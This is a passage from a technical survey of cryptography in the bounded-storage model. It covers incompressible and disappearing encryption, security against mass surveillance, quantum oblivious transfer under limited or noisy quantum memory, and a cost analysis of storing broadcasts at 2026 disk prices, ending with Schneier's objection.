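Guan and colleagues solve this with functional encryption, in which a secret key reveals only the result of a particular function of the encrypted data. Alice encrypts the seed together with a flag of 0. Bob's key contains a random string v and returns the encrypted string unchanged if the flag is 0, or XORed with v if the flag is 1. Suppose the seed is 0110 and v is 1010. Encrypting 1100 with flag 1 would give Bob the same result as encrypting 0110 with flag 0, because 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110. Eve can't tell these two ciphertexts apart, even with Bob's key.

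Alice never uses flag 1, which is used only in the proof. The string 1100 gives no information about the seed without v, and Eve doesn't see v until step 4. It is as if the seed were chosen after she discarded part of R, which is the situation extractors are designed for. The simple kind of functional encryption needed here can be built from any public-key encryption scheme.

In this game, Eve's computing power is still limited after she gets the key. Incompressible encryption therefore protects a message if the secret key leaks later, but the definition doesn't guarantee secrecy if someone later breaks the public-key encryption itself. The computational assumption has to hold for as long as the message needs to stay secret.

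### Ciphertext and key sizes

If m is 10 TB, a one-page message needs a ciphertext of at least 10 TB. Guan and colleagues note that a gigabit connection carries about that much in a day. Eve would have to keep all of it, perhaps for years, to read one page. Storing one such ciphertext for each of a million people would take 10 exabytes.

This is wasteful if Alice has a lot to send, so researchers have looked for schemes in which a long ciphertext carries a long message. The rate of a scheme is the message length divided by the ciphertext length, and the ideal rate is 1. In the table, ℓ is the message length, λ is the security parameter, and p(λ) is a polynomial in λ that may differ between entries.

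| Scheme | Ciphertext length | Key size | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziembowski, shared key, used once | Slightly more than m + 2ℓ | ℓ plus the seed | None |
| Guan and colleagues, basic | m + ℓ × p(λ) | Public and secret: p(λ) | Any public-key encryption |
| Guan and colleagues, rate 1 | m + p(λ) | Public: p(λ); secret: at least ℓ | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Branco and colleagues, rate 1 | m + p(λ) | Public: ℓ^c × p(λ), with c between ½ and 1 | Diffie-Hellman, plus one of two other standard assumptions |

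Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and do the same thing. Its existence is among the strongest assumptions in cryptography. Branco, Döttling and Dujmović, in *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions*, avoid this assumption, but their scheme has a longer public key. They also prove security against an Eve who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, which the earlier work didn't consider.

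Branco and colleagues wanted a ciphertext barely longer than the message, which leaves no room for a long random string. They mask the message with a pad stretched from a short seed, and then extract a mask for the seed from the masked message. If Eve discards part of the masked message, she should lose the seed as well. But a masked message of several gigabytes contains only as much real randomness as its seed, perhaps 128 bits, which is too little for the extractor. They therefore also apply an incompressible encoding, invented by Moran and Wichs, which makes the masked message computationally indistinguishable from a string with plenty of randomness.

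A rate near 1 also means that Bob needs a lot of memory. If he could decrypt the beginning of the message from the beginning of the ciphertext, Eve could store that part and decrypt it later. So he can't output anything until nearly the whole ciphertext has arrived, and by then his memory must contain nearly the whole message. With the basic scheme, he needs only a little more memory than the length of the message, however long the ciphertext is.

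### Storing one per cent of everyone's messages

A government might record the encrypted traffic of a whole population and later obtain the keys of people who interest it. Guan, Wichs and Zhandry (2023), in *Multi-Instance Randomness Extraction and Security against Bounded-Storage Mass Surveillance*, ask what security can be guaranteed against a government that can store only 1 per cent of that traffic but eventually gets every key.

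The adversary can always store 1 per cent of the ciphertexts in full and read those. Ideally, it could do no better. But if the messages are encrypted with a one-time pad, it could store the first 1 per cent of every ciphertext and later read the beginning of everybody's messages. If they are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, it could reduce each ciphertext to the encrypted answer to one question, such as whether the message insults the leader, and later learn that answer for the entire population.

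Incompressible encryption as defined above covers only one ciphertext at a time, so it gives no guarantee even if Eve compresses two ciphertexts into the space of one.

The new problem is one of extraction. Suppose t users each have a long random string in their ciphertext, and Eve stores 1 per cent of the total. Together the strings keep about 99 per cent of their min-entropy, but nobody knows how it is distributed among them. Each user applies an extractor to their own string with their own seed. About 99 per cent of the outputs should look uniform, even to someone who sees all the seeds and all the other outputs.

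The single-block lemma used for signatures is not enough here. It shows that many blocks are unpredictable given the blocks before them, but Eve may learn something about a block from later ones. For example, if the XOR of all the blocks is zero, each block is determined by the others. Eve sees only a short extract from each block, but with a billion users and million-bit blocks, even one bit from each of the other blocks adds up to about a thousand times the length of a block.

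Guan and colleagues proved the result for particular extractors, including the XOR of randomly marked positions and one based on Reed-Muller codes that needs a much shorter seed. If the result failed for too many users, one could predict each of those users' extracted bits better than chance from everyone else's. Predictions for many different seeds would narrow each such user's whole block down to a short list, much as in Lu's proof for his cipher. The blocks together would then be easier to guess than their min-entropy allows.

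Making those predictions requires the extracted bits of all the other users, for many different seeds. Guessing these separately for every block would mean guessing more bits than the block contains. Guan and colleagues instead guess the bits for a few seeds and combine them to get the bits for many more. For example, if the XOR of the bits at the positions marked by 110 is 1 and the XOR of those marked by 011 is 0, then the XOR of those marked by 101 must be 1. Twenty correct guesses per user give the results for about a million seeds, any two of which are independent, and this is enough to make the predictions.

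Replacing the usual extractor with one of this kind makes the earlier incompressible schemes, including Dziembowski's and the public-key ones, secure against mass surveillance under essentially the same assumptions. An adversary who stores a given share of the ciphertexts learns something about roughly that share of the messages, and lengthening the ciphertexts brings the two shares as close together as desired. Guan and colleagues don't know whether every extractor has this property. Dinur and colleagues independently proved that universal hash functions, which need long seeds, have it.

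The guarantee limits how many people the government can spy on, but not which people. If it knows in advance whose messages it wants, it can use its 1 per cent on them.

Each user can also send only a limited number of messages with a key of fixed length. In the security proof, a simulator must produce ciphertexts before it knows the messages, and later find a key that decrypts the stored ones correctly. It can't make a 1,000-bit key fit more than about 1,000 independent message bits. A random oracle removes this limit, because the simulator can then choose the oracle's answers to fit the messages. But for public-key encryption in that setting, replacing the oracle with a real hash function can make the scheme insecure, and there is a simple attack if the public-key part is fully homomorphic.

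### Disappearing ciphertexts and signatures

Guan and Zhandry's slightly earlier disappearing cryptography makes the stronger assumption that Eve's memory is limited the whole time, so she sees a ciphertext only as a stream and can never hold all of it. In the incompressible setting, she may examine the complete ciphertext in unlimited working memory before she compresses it. An incompressible scheme that honest users can run in small memory is therefore also a disappearing one, but a disappearing scheme need not be incompressible.

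A disappearing ciphertext helps if someone forces Bob to hand over his key. He can give them the real one, because they no longer have the ciphertext it would decrypt. Disappearing signatures prevent a different attack, in which Eve holds back a signed message and delivers it later, when it will do more damage. Ordinary signatures don't stop this, because they are still valid when the message arrives.

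Guan and Zhandry's constructions relied on a new kind of program obfuscation that nobody has proved possible. Guan and colleagues replaced them with much simpler ones. To sign a message, Alice picks a random string longer than Eve's storage, signs the string and the message together with an ordinary signature scheme, and sends all three. Eve can't reproduce the string because she couldn't store all of it, and if she uses a different one she has to forge an ordinary signature. The scheme needs only one-way functions, and the message and signature together are m + ℓ + p(λ) bits long.

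Here the computational assumption prevents forgery, and it has to hold for as long as anyone accepts Alice's signatures. The memory limit prevents replay, and it has to hold from the moment Eve receives the signature until she tries to use it.

### Keys too large to steal

The bounded retrieval model reverses the sizes, so the secret key is huge and the ciphertexts are small. The aim is to protect a key on a computer that an intruder may break into. She can run any program there but can send out only a limited amount of data.

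Suppose the key is 100 GB long, an intruder copies 10 GB, and each use of the key depends on many bits at unpredictable positions. As with broadcasts, she will almost certainly lack some of those bits, and the proofs need extractors or similar tools because she might send out functions of the key instead of copying its bits. Dziembowski observes that theorems about bounded storage also apply here, although the practical assumptions are nearly opposite. The bounded storage model assumes that data is easier to transmit than to store, whereas here storage is plentiful and transmission is the bottleneck.

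*IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) describes how such systems typically work. The public key is small, and decryption reads only a few parts of the secret key, with the ciphertext determining which ones. Generating the secret key takes a long time, but the owner has to do it only once. Moran and Wichs showed that the key can encode useful data, such as files the owner wanted to keep anyway, so the space it takes up need not be wasted.

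The limit on retrieval must cover everything intruders take while the key is in use, since ten break-ins at 10 GB each would yield an entire 100 GB key. Public-key versions also need a computational assumption, because an adversary with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key from the public one without breaking into anything. In 2006 Dziembowski could argue that downloading 1 GB from an ordinary PC took considerable time. At a gigabit per second it takes eight seconds, so today the owner would need a much larger key or a way to detect large transfers.

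### Block ciphers and memory-limited attacks

A memory limit can also strengthen encryption that doesn't rely on long transmissions. A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble blocks of a fixed length, say 80 bits. To encrypt an 80-bit message, Alice can pick a random 80-bit string, scramble it, XOR the result with her message, and send this along with the random string. If she picks the same random string twice, she XORs both messages with the same pad, which reveals the XOR of the two messages.

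A repetition is likely after about 2^40 messages, or a trillion. But Eve notices it only if she still has the earlier ciphertext, and storing all the ciphertexts takes about 22 TB. If she has room for only a million (about 21 MB), she has to wait for about 2^60 messages.

Since 22 TB is not much, Alice might want a scheme that stays secure against an Eve with more memory. She can pick many random strings for each message, encrypt each one with the cipher, and apply an extractor to the results. The table of the cipher's outputs on every possible block takes the place of X. For 80-bit blocks, this table has about 80 × 2^80 bits, so an Eve with fewer than 2^80 bits of memory (about 150 zettabytes) knows very little about a random sample of its entries. Such a scheme can be provably secure for more than 2^100 messages with a 128-bit key, although each 10-byte message needs about 26 KB of random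 strings.

The proof treats the scrambled blocks as truly random, which is a computational assumption about the cipher. This assumption must hold even against an attacker who runs for longer than 2^80 steps, so the key must be longer than the block. Eve's memory must stay limited for as long as Alice uses the key. If someone later breaks the cipher or steals the key, every ciphertext that Eve kept becomes readable, so the scheme does not provide everlasting security.

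Memory also matters for double encryption, in which Alice encrypts each block twice with different keys. Cryptographers usually consider this hardly better than encrypting once, because an attacker can encrypt a known message under every possible first key, decrypt its ciphertext under every possible second key, and look for a match. With 128-bit keys, this takes about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, but it requires storing about 2^128 values. With room for 2^64 values, the best known attack takes about 2^160 steps. Nobody has proved that a faster attack is impossible, but any such attack would also be a faster way to check, with little memory, whether two long lists share an entry.

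## Limits on quantum storage

A large enough disk can hold an exact copy of any classical transmission. If Alice sends qubits instead, Bob can't write them to a disk without measuring them, and measuring can destroy the information they carry. Protocols that use qubits can therefore allow an adversary unlimited classical storage and computing power, and limit only quantum memory, which stores qubits without measuring them. In this section, k is the number of qubits sent, m is the number the adversary can store, and n is the number each honest party can store.

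A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as the polarization of a photon. Alice can encode a bit in a photon using one of two bases. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis, the two diagonal directions stand for 0 and 1. Bob gets Alice's bit if he measures in the basis she used, but if he measures in the other one, he gets a random bit and the photon no longer carries hers. He can't copy the photon's state before measuring, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown qubit. If he doesn't know the basis yet, he has to keep the state in a quantum memory until he finds out to be sure of getting the bit.

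### Oblivious transfer with qubits

In the simplest protocol of Damgård and colleagues, Alice sends one message bit, which reaches Bob half the time.

1. Alice picks a random string of k bits and one of the two bases. She sends k photons, each encoding one bit of the string in that basis.
2. Bob picks a basis at random and measures every photon in it as it arrives.
3. Alice announces her basis, a random hash function that reduces k bits to one, and her message bit XORed with the hash of her string.
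4. If Bob chose the same basis, he has her string and can recover the message. Otherwise his results are random and he learns nothing.

Alice never finds out whether Bob got the message, because he sends her nothing. Neither needs quantum memory, since Alice can prepare the photons one at a time and Bob measures each one immediately.

If Bob could store all the photons until step 3, he would always measure them in the right basis and get the message. Damgård and colleagues proved that the protocol is secure if he can store fewer than half of them. This limit applies only at the moment before step 3. Until then, he may process all the photons together in a quantum computer of any size.

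A cheating Bob could also measure at an angle halfway between the two bases and read each bit correctly with probability 85 per cent, whichever basis Alice used. But with 100 photons he would get the whole string right only about once in 7.5 million attempts, and the hash makes partial knowledge of the string nearly useless.

### Why storing less than half is not enough

The proof treats Alice as if she chose her basis only after Bob had reduced what he held to m qubits. She could do this by sending him one photon from each of k entangled pairs and measuring her own photons later, and Bob could not distinguish this from the actual protocol.

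Suppose k is 1,000 and Bob can store 400 qubits. For each basis, list the strings that Alice would get with a probability of more than 2^−480, given Bob's classical records. Each list has fewer than 2^480 entries. Damgård and colleagues proved an uncertainty relation for any two such lists. The probability that Alice's result is on the rectilinear list if she measures in that basis, plus the corresponding probability for the diagonal basis, is at most

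(1 + √(L₁ × L₂ / 2^k))²,

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the lists. Here that is about 1 + 2^−19. If one list almost certainly contains her result, the other almost certainly doesn't. Because she chooses the basis by tossing a coin, her result is on neither list at least about half the time.

In those cases Bob's classical records leave about 480 bits of min-entropy. His 400 stored qubits reduce this by at most 400 bits, so to him the hash is still within about 2^−40 of a uniformly random bit.

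Alice can't replace the random hash with the XOR of all her bits, although XOR works well in the classical ciphers. Bob could measure the photons two at a time with a joint measurement that gives him the XOR of each pair's bits for both bases at once. When Alice announced her basis, he could combine the results for that basis to get the message every time, without any quantum memory.

### Two messages and commitments

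In a later version by Damgård and colleagues, Bob chooses between two messages, s₀ and s₁. Alice picks a random basis for each photon. Bob measures all the photons in the rectilinear basis if he wants s₀, or in the diagonal basis if he wants s₁. Alice then announces her bases. She hashes the bits of the rectilinear photons into a pad for s₀ and the bits of the diagonal photons into a pad for s₁.

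This protocol is secure only if a cheating Bob stores less than about a quarter of the k photons. Because the bases are random, he lacks about half a bit of information per photon, or k/2 bits in total. He may split that uncertainty evenly between the two messages, which leaves only k/4 bits to protect each one.

The same idea gives a commitment scheme in which Alice commits without sending anything. Bob sends photons in random bases, and she measures them all in the rectilinear basis to commit to 0, or in the diagonal basis to commit to 1. She later reveals her choice and her results, and he checks her results for the photons he sent in that basis. If she could store the photons, she could wait until the reveal to choose her bit.

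Classical protocols with one long round are secure only if the adversary's memory is at most about the square of the honest parties' memory. This limit does not apply to the quantum protocols, because the honest parties need no quantum memory. To tolerate an adversary with more quantum memory, Alice only has to send more photons.

### Noisy memories

A real quantum memory may hold many qubits but damage them. Stephanie Wehner, Christian Schaffner and Barbara Terhal therefore proposed the noisy-storage model in *Cryptography from Noisy Storage* (2007), which sets no limit on the number of stored qubits but assumes that storage adds noise to each one. During a pause in the protocol, Bob must either measure his qubits or store them in this noisy memory. If the honest parties' equipment is perfect, oblivious transfer is secure with any amount of storage noise against a Bob who stores each qubit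 separately.

Honest users' equipment also makes errors. As in the classical protocols, the information Alice sends to correct them helps a cheating Bob repair the errors in his memory. Schaffner, Terhal and Wehner (2008) showed in *Robust Cryptography in the Noisy-Quantum-Storage Model* that the protocol can still be secure if the error rate of the connection is at most 11 per cent and the connection is less noisy than Bob's memory. Their result is for depolarizing noise, which sometimes replaces a qubit with a completely random one.

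Later work allowed Bob to encode all his qubits together before storing them. For a broad class of memories, the protocol is secure if

C × m/k < ½,

where C is the classical capacity, the number of ordinary bits that each stored qubit can reliably carry. A perfect memory has C = 1, which gives the limit of one half again. If each qubit survives with probability 75 per cent and otherwise becomes random, C is about 0.46. The protocol is then secure even if Bob stores every photon.

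### Storing all but a small fraction

For perfect memories, it was unclear whether security was possible when Bob could store more than half of what Alice sent. Mandayam and Wehner (2010) proved in *Achieving the physical limits of the bounded-storage model* that it is possible as long as Bob has to leave out some constant fraction, however small. No protocol is secure if he can store everything.

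The limit of one half comes from using two bases. Mandayam and Wehner replace the qubits with systems that have d distinguishable states instead of two, and use d + 1 bases. Bob is then less likely to measure in the right basis, and measuring in a wrong one gives him no useful information. The protocol is secure if the fraction he can store is less than (log₂(d + 1) − 1)/log₂ d.

| States per system (d) | Fraction a cheater may store | Fraction an honest Bob measures correctly |
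|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 4 | 66% | 20% |
| 16 | 77% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 0.1% |

The honest parties still need no quantum memory, but the protocol quickly becomes harder to carry out as the cheater's storage grows. To withstand a cheater who stores 90 per cent, they need equipment for 1,025 different bases, and Bob can use only about one in a thousand of his measurements. Mandayam and Wehner say that such protocols would be much harder to build, and that for large d the errors shrink very slowly as Alice sends more. They present the result as an exploration of the model's physical limits.

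### Experiments

Erven, Ng and colleagues (2013) carried out the protocol in *An Experimental Implementation of Oblivious Transfer in the Noisy Storage Model*. They used modified equipment for quantum key distribution, in which two people who trust each other use qubits to agree on a key. A source produced pairs of entangled photons and sent one of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob.

| Quantity | Value |
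|---|---|
| Photon pairs produced | 80 million |
| Overall transmission | 1.5% |
| Pairs that both parties detected | 1,347,412 in about 50 seconds |
| Error rate | 0.93% |
| Pause before Alice announced her bases | 1 second |
| Assumed limit on Bob's memory | 160,000 qubits, each surviving with probability 75% |
| Length of each random string | 1,366 bits |
| Chance that security fails | Less than one in a million |

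The exchange took about three minutes, most of it spent on error correction. Alice got two random strings, and Bob got the one he had chosen. Alice could then use the strings as one-time pads for two messages.

The assumed memory could hold only 0.2 per cent of the pairs produced, but that is equivalent to about 12 per cent of the pairs both parties detected. Losses also give Bob a way to cheat. The source occasionally emits two pairs at once, and the proof assumes that he learns everything about those. With a perfect connection, he could report ordinary photons as lost and keep only those from double emissions. Alice therefore checks that the number of losses he reports matches what she expects from their equipment.

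Errors were a bigger problem. At this transmission, the protocol would have produced nothing if the error rate had reached 0.954 per cent. Even with 25 per cent transmission, the limit would have been 2.38 per cent, while quantum key distribution tolerates about 11 per cent. Erven and colleagues conclude that most existing key distribution systems would need more than a software update to run the protocol. Their analysis used a simplified model of the detectors and left out several known attacks on detectors.

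Furrer, Gehring and colleagues (*Continuous-Variable Protocol for Oblivious Transfer in the Noisy-Storage Model*, 2017) encoded information in light-wave properties that can take any value, as ordinary optical telecommunications do, rather than in single photons. Their experiment ran at a telecommunications wavelength. The protocol uses every signal, whereas the single-photon protocol keeps only those that Bob detects.

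A proof that allowed Bob to process the signals in any way before storing them gave very pessimistic rates. Furrer and colleagues obtained much better rates by assuming that he can use only Gaussian operations. They calculated the conditions under which the protocol is secure with 200,000 signals, compared with 100 million for unrestricted operations. The more practical result therefore assumes limits on both Bob's operations and his storage.

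### Programs that run only once

A one-time program lets its recipient run a secret program on one input and learn nothing else about it. Ordinary software can't do this, because anyone can copy it and run it again. Earlier constructions needed special devices that held two strings and released only one. *Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (Barhoush and Salvail, 2025) replaces each device with a quantum oblivious transfer. The recipient's input determines the bases in which he measures, so he has to choose that input while the photons are arriving.

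One-time programs give a simple way to encrypt with a shared key. Alice's ciphertext is a program that outputs the message if the input is the right key and an error otherwise. Someone without the key gets one guess per ciphertext, and learning the key later doesn't help, because the photons are gone.

This version fails if Eve can alter a ciphertext and see whether Bob can decrypt it. She could change the program so that it gives an error for every key beginning with 0, learn the first bit of the key from Bob's reaction, and repeat this for the other bits. Barhoush and Salvail prevent this by using two linked programs, in which the output of one determines Bob's input to the other.

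The honest parties need no quantum memory, while the adversary's memory can be as large as any fixed polynomial in the security parameter if the transmission is long enough. Common photon sources require Bob to report which photons arrived, so sending a program without a reply from him would need a different kind of source. The security proof also relies on a simulator with unlimited computing power, which makes it risky to combine these programs with cryptography based on computational assumptions.

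### Public keys, signatures and tokens

Public-key encryption is harder because Alice has to prepare a separate quantum copy of the public key for each of the many people who need it. An adversary could collect the copies one after another, reusing the same quantum memory, and gradually work out the secret key.

Barhoush and Salvail solve this with program broadcast. Alice sends each user a one-time program with its output masked, along with qubits that contain the mask. She announces how to measure those qubits only after everyone has received a copy, so every user has to store them until then. For a program with 100-bit outputs, an honest user stores 1,200 qubits. An adversary who can store a million qubits can get at most 5,000 outputs, and Alice makes the secret program large enough that these don't help predict any others.

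To encrypt a message to Alice, a user runs the broadcast program once and uses the result as a key that only the two of them know. The full version of the paper by Barhoush and Salvail builds signatures in a similar way. It also describes encryption tokens, each of which can encrypt only one message. Alice distributes tokens in waves and needs a new key for each wave, so the amount of secret key she uses grows with time.

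| Scheme | Honest party's quantum memory | Adversary's quantum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Damgård and colleagues, one message | None | Less than k/2 |
| Damgård and colleagues, two messages | None | Less than about k/4 |
| Mandayam and Wehner | None | Any fixed fraction of k below 1, if d is large enough |
| One-time programs and shared-key encryption | None | Any fixed polynomial |
| Public-key encryption, signatures and encryption tokens | n | About e^√n |

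Ignoring constant factors, 400 qubits of honest memory would be enough against an adversary with about 485 million qubits. In the classical signature scheme, where the gap is quadratic, 400 bits would be enough against an adversary with 160,000 bits. Barhoush and Salvail also prove that public-key schemes of this kind need some honest quantum memory if the number of copies is unlimited, because an adversary could otherwise process every copy as it arrived.

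No one can build a one-time program that the recipient can store and run later, either. A recipient who can get one output from the stored program can also reverse the computation, recover the program almost undamaged, and run it again.

### What a cheater's memory would have to do

To break these protocols, an adversary needs a quantum memory that can take in photons as they arrive, hold a large share of them at once, and preserve them until Alice announces her bases. In 2013, according to Erven and colleagues, quantum memories typically lost their contents within a few milliseconds. Some systems had kept qubits intact for seconds or even minutes, but nobody had shown that these systems could accurately load a qubit from another system and then store it. Existing memories could hold only a handful of photons, while the experiment allowed for 160,000 stored qubits.

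In their 2025 paper, Barhoush and Salvail expect quantum storage to remain very expensive for the foreseeable future, and very limited in size if the stored states are to be accurate enough. They consider their public-key schemes hard to build because honest users would also need quantum memory. Progress in quantum computing could overturn their forecast about storage, because quantum computers also need qubits that last.

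Error correction would let a cheater store qubits for longer, but fewer of them, because it spreads each protected qubit over many physical ones. Alice and Bob can counter longer storage by pausing longer, which only delays the protocol because they have already measured their photons. If error correction made storage times practically unlimited, pausing would no longer help, and they would have to send more photons than the cheater could store.

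The two-message protocol needs more than four million photons to be secure against an adversary with a perfect memory of a million qubits. Collecting them at the detection rate of the 2013 experiment would take about two and a half minutes, before any allowance for errors.

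## What it costs to exceed an adversary's storage

The classical protocols need a transmission longer than Eve's memory, but no quantum equipment. Whether Alice and Bob can afford one depends on the prices of sending and storing a bit. In 1997 Cachin and Maurer described their scheme as a way to exploit the gap between fast communication and mass storage. Storage has since become so cheap that a determined hobbyist could store the transmission in their example.

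### The price of a terabyte

Anderson, Draelos and colleagues surveyed storage technology for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, to work out how much an adversary could record (*Key Management and Encryption under the Bounded Storage Model*, 2005). Disks then cost about $1 per gigabyte, a thousandth of the price fifteen years earlier. Magnetic tape cost about three cents per gigabyte, but tape drives wrote too slowly to keep up with a fast broadcast.

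Anderson and colleagues expected the density of data on disks to rise by at most another factor of ten, and prices to fall in proportion, to about ten cents per gigabyte. By November 2022, the cloud storage company Backblaze was paying 1.4 cents per gigabyte. Anyone who had planned a broadcast around the 2005 forecast would have underestimated by a factor of seven how much storage Eve could buy with a given budget.

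Prices have risen since then because data centres for AI are buying most of the supply. An 8 TB disk that cost about $200 in September 2025 cost about $400 a year later, according to Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026). Prices for large customers have risen much less. Asianet Newsable's *STX Stock Rallies As Much As 9% After-Hours On Q4 Beat* reports that Seagate, one of the three companies that make hard disks, took in $3.6 billion and shipped 218 exabytes (218 million terabytes) in the quarter that ended on 3 July 2026. That is about $17 per terabyte, or slightly less if some of the revenue came from other products. Seagate's price per unit of capacity rose only 10 per cent over the year, though its forecast for the next quarter implied a rise closer to 20 per cent.

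The table applies these prices to the 1997 satellite example, in which a day of broadcasting at 16 Gbit/s comes to about 185 TB.

| Date | Buyer | Disk price per TB | Cost of storing 185 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Typical price in Anderson and colleagues | About $1,000 | $185,000 |
| 2009 | Backblaze | $114 | $21,000 |
| November 2022 | Backblaze | $14 | $2,600 |
| April to June 2026 | Average Seagate customer | $17 | $3,100 |
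| September 2026 | Retail buyer of 8 TB disks | $50 | $9,300 |

These prices cover only the disks, not computers, electricity or staff. Eve could instead rent the space. *The Storage Squeeze* (Vervaet, 2026) gives 2026 rates of $6.95 and $7.99 per terabyte a month at two cloud providers, so keeping the whole broadcast would cost her between $1,300 and $1,500 a month.

### The 1997 example at today's prices

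If disk prices fell steadily between 1990 and 2005, a gigabyte cost around $40 in 1997, and storing the satellite broadcast would have cost around $7 million. Cachin and Maurer thought governments could afford this. Storing the 100 TB they allowed Eve now costs $1,700, and storing the rest of the broadcast would cost another $1,400.

The later examples are also out of date. Eve could now spend about $26,000 to store all of Dziembowski and Maurer's broadcast, which was twelve times as long as the memory they assumed she had.

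To make Eve spend $7 million on disks today, Alice and Bob would need a broadcast of about 420 petabytes. Sending it in a day would take 39 Tbit/s, about 2,400 times the speed of the original satellite.

None of this exposes messages that Alice and Bob encrypted in 1997, because their secrecy depends only on what Eve could store on the day of the broadcast.

### What the shortage changes

The 2026 hard drive shortage helps Alice and Bob a little. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and academic researchers are struggling to find or afford drives, and an eavesdropper of that size would have the same trouble. Protasov's *Hard Drive Shortage 2026* (2026) tracks the price of a reconditioned 24 TB disk, which rose from $299 to $699 in a year before the disk sold out. Switching to flash memory wouldn't help the eavesdropper, because it costs 16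 times as much as disk, according to Tom's Hardware's *SSDs now cost 16x more than HDDs*.

But doubling the disk price helps Alice and Bob only as much as doubling the length of the broadcast. The price also includes a large profit. Chen (2026), in *What Seagate's blowout quarter signals about the next two years*, puts Seagate's gross margin at nearly 53 per cent, which means a terabyte costs the company about $8 to make. A government that built its own disks, or bought them before the shortage, would not pay the current market price.

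The shortage also comes from rapid growth in the world's storage. In three months, Seagate shipped nearly 200 exabytes to data centres, about 90 per cent of its shipments. Its total shipped capacity was 34 per cent higher than a year earlier. Most of its production into 2028 already has a buyer, so a new adversary might have to wait for an exabyte of disks. A large cloud company, or a government that could compel one, could free that much space by deleting data.

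### Sending more than an adversary can hold

The next table shows how long it takes, at 1 Tbit/s, to send as much data as Eve can store. The last column is the square root of her storage in bits. Ignoring constant factors, this is how much storage Alice and Bob each need if they share no key and use a single broadcast.

| Eve's storage | Price at $17 per TB | Time to send that much at 1 Tbit/s | Storage for Alice and Bob |
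|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petabyte | $17,000 | 2.2 hours | 11 MB |
| 1 exabyte | $17 million | 93 days | 350 MB |
| 1 zettabyte | $17 billion | 250 years | 11 GB |

Bandwidth is the bottleneck, because a phone has enough memory for the last column, even in the bottom row. If Alice and Bob already share a key, they need even less memory. In the Harvard Gazette's *Code conquers computer snoops* (2001), Michael Rabin pointed out that keys of 1,000 bytes each for 10,000 correspondents take up only 10 MB.

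The times in the table are also minimums, because the broadcast has to be longer than Eve's storage. In Dziembowski and Maurer's practical example, Eve can store 8 per cent of the broadcast. At that ratio, protection against an exabyte of storage takes more than three years at 1 Tbit/s.

When Cachin and Maurer were writing, communications satellites carried between 1 and 10 Gbit/s, and an experimental fibre network had a capacity of 1 Tbit/s, though its builders had demonstrated only 130 Gbit/s. A single long-distance fibre can now carry tens of terabits per second. Sending an exabyte takes three days at 30 Tbit/s, compared with 93 days at 1 Tbit/s. But everyone who uses the broadcast then needs a connection to that fibre and equipment that can pick out bits at full speed.

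Disk production is even faster. Seagate ships an exabyte of storage about every ten hours. To match that one company's output, a broadcaster would have to send 222 Tbit/s continuously.

Juang (2009), in *Practical Implementation and Analysis of Hyper-Encryption*, a thesis that Rabin co-supervised, doubted that the assumption about storage would hold. Bandwidth and storage were both getting cheaper, and bandwidth was not clearly getting cheaper faster. Juang also argued that adding disks on the ground costs much less than upgrading satellites in orbit.

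### Whether write speed protects the broadcast

Anderson and colleagues thought earlier work had overlooked another limit on Eve, the speed at which she can write. Even with an exabyte of disks, she can't record the whole stream if ten bits go past in the time it takes to store one.

Their analysis shows that Eve can get round this with more machines. In 2005, two computers with four disks each could take turns recording a stream of 400 MB/s. While one filled its disks, which took about 5,000 seconds, a technician could replace the disks in the other. Eve could also split a faster stream among many computers, each recording 200 MB/s. A cluster of 64 could record 12.8 GB/s as long as somebody kept supplying disks. Custom hardware gave her little further advantage.

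Storing a day of that stream would have cost about $1.1 million in disks in 2005 and would now cost about $18,000. Even at 2005 speeds, about 600 computers could record 1 Tbit/s, so write speed raises Eve's costs but does not set a separate limit.

### A margin that grows only in proportion

Besides everlasting security, Cachin and Maurer saw two advantages in relying on a memory limit. Their proofs need no other assumption about Eve, and storage costs are easy to estimate because they grow in proportion to capacity. They also considered this proportional growth a drawback.

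In an ordinary cipher, Alice can add ten bits to her key with almost no extra work, and Eve then has to try 1,024 times as many keys. In the bounded storage model, the broadcaster has to send 1,024 times as much data to make Eve store 1,024 times as much. A broadcast that took a day would take nearly three years, or the broadcaster would need 1,024 channels.

The economics therefore depend on the ratio between the cost of storing a bit and the cost of sending it, which a longer broadcast does not improve. Rabin estimated in 2001 that storing all the bits would cost billions of dollars a year, and that producing and broadcasting them would be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. He put the cost of running a satellite system at a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and said that encryption would always have the advantage over decryption.

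At 2026 prices, storing a broadcast is expensive only if the broadcast is very fast. A satellite that sends 10 Gbit/s all year transmits about 39 petabytes, which Eve can store on $660,000 worth of disks, a small fraction of the tens of millions of dollars that Rabin's satellites would cost to run. To make her spend a billion dollars a year, the system would have to send 15 Tbit/s continuously. At 2005 disk prices, roughly 250 Gbit/s would have been enough.

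Rabin argued that the whole world could share the expense of one broadcast. But Eve can also spread her costs, because she can use a single recording against everyone who relied on that broadcast.

### Schneier's objection

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) responded to newspaper reports of Rabin's work by predicting that nobody would ever use it. He accepted that the mathematics was interesting, but complained that the press had ignored Maurer's earlier work. His main argument was that strong encryption is the one security problem that people have already solved. He compared better ciphers to a huge stake in the ground that the enemy is supposed to run into. Making the stake two miles high instead of one doesn't help, he argued, because a sensible attacker walks around it. He also argued that a company able to launch a satellite would find something more useful to broadcast than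 random numbers.

This objection is hard to dispute for most messages. Attackers usually steal keys or break into computers, and a storage-bounded cipher does not stop them from reading a message on Alice's screen. The objection is weaker for secrets that must last for decades, because Schneier's "secure algorithms" rest on the unproven assumptions that the model avoids.

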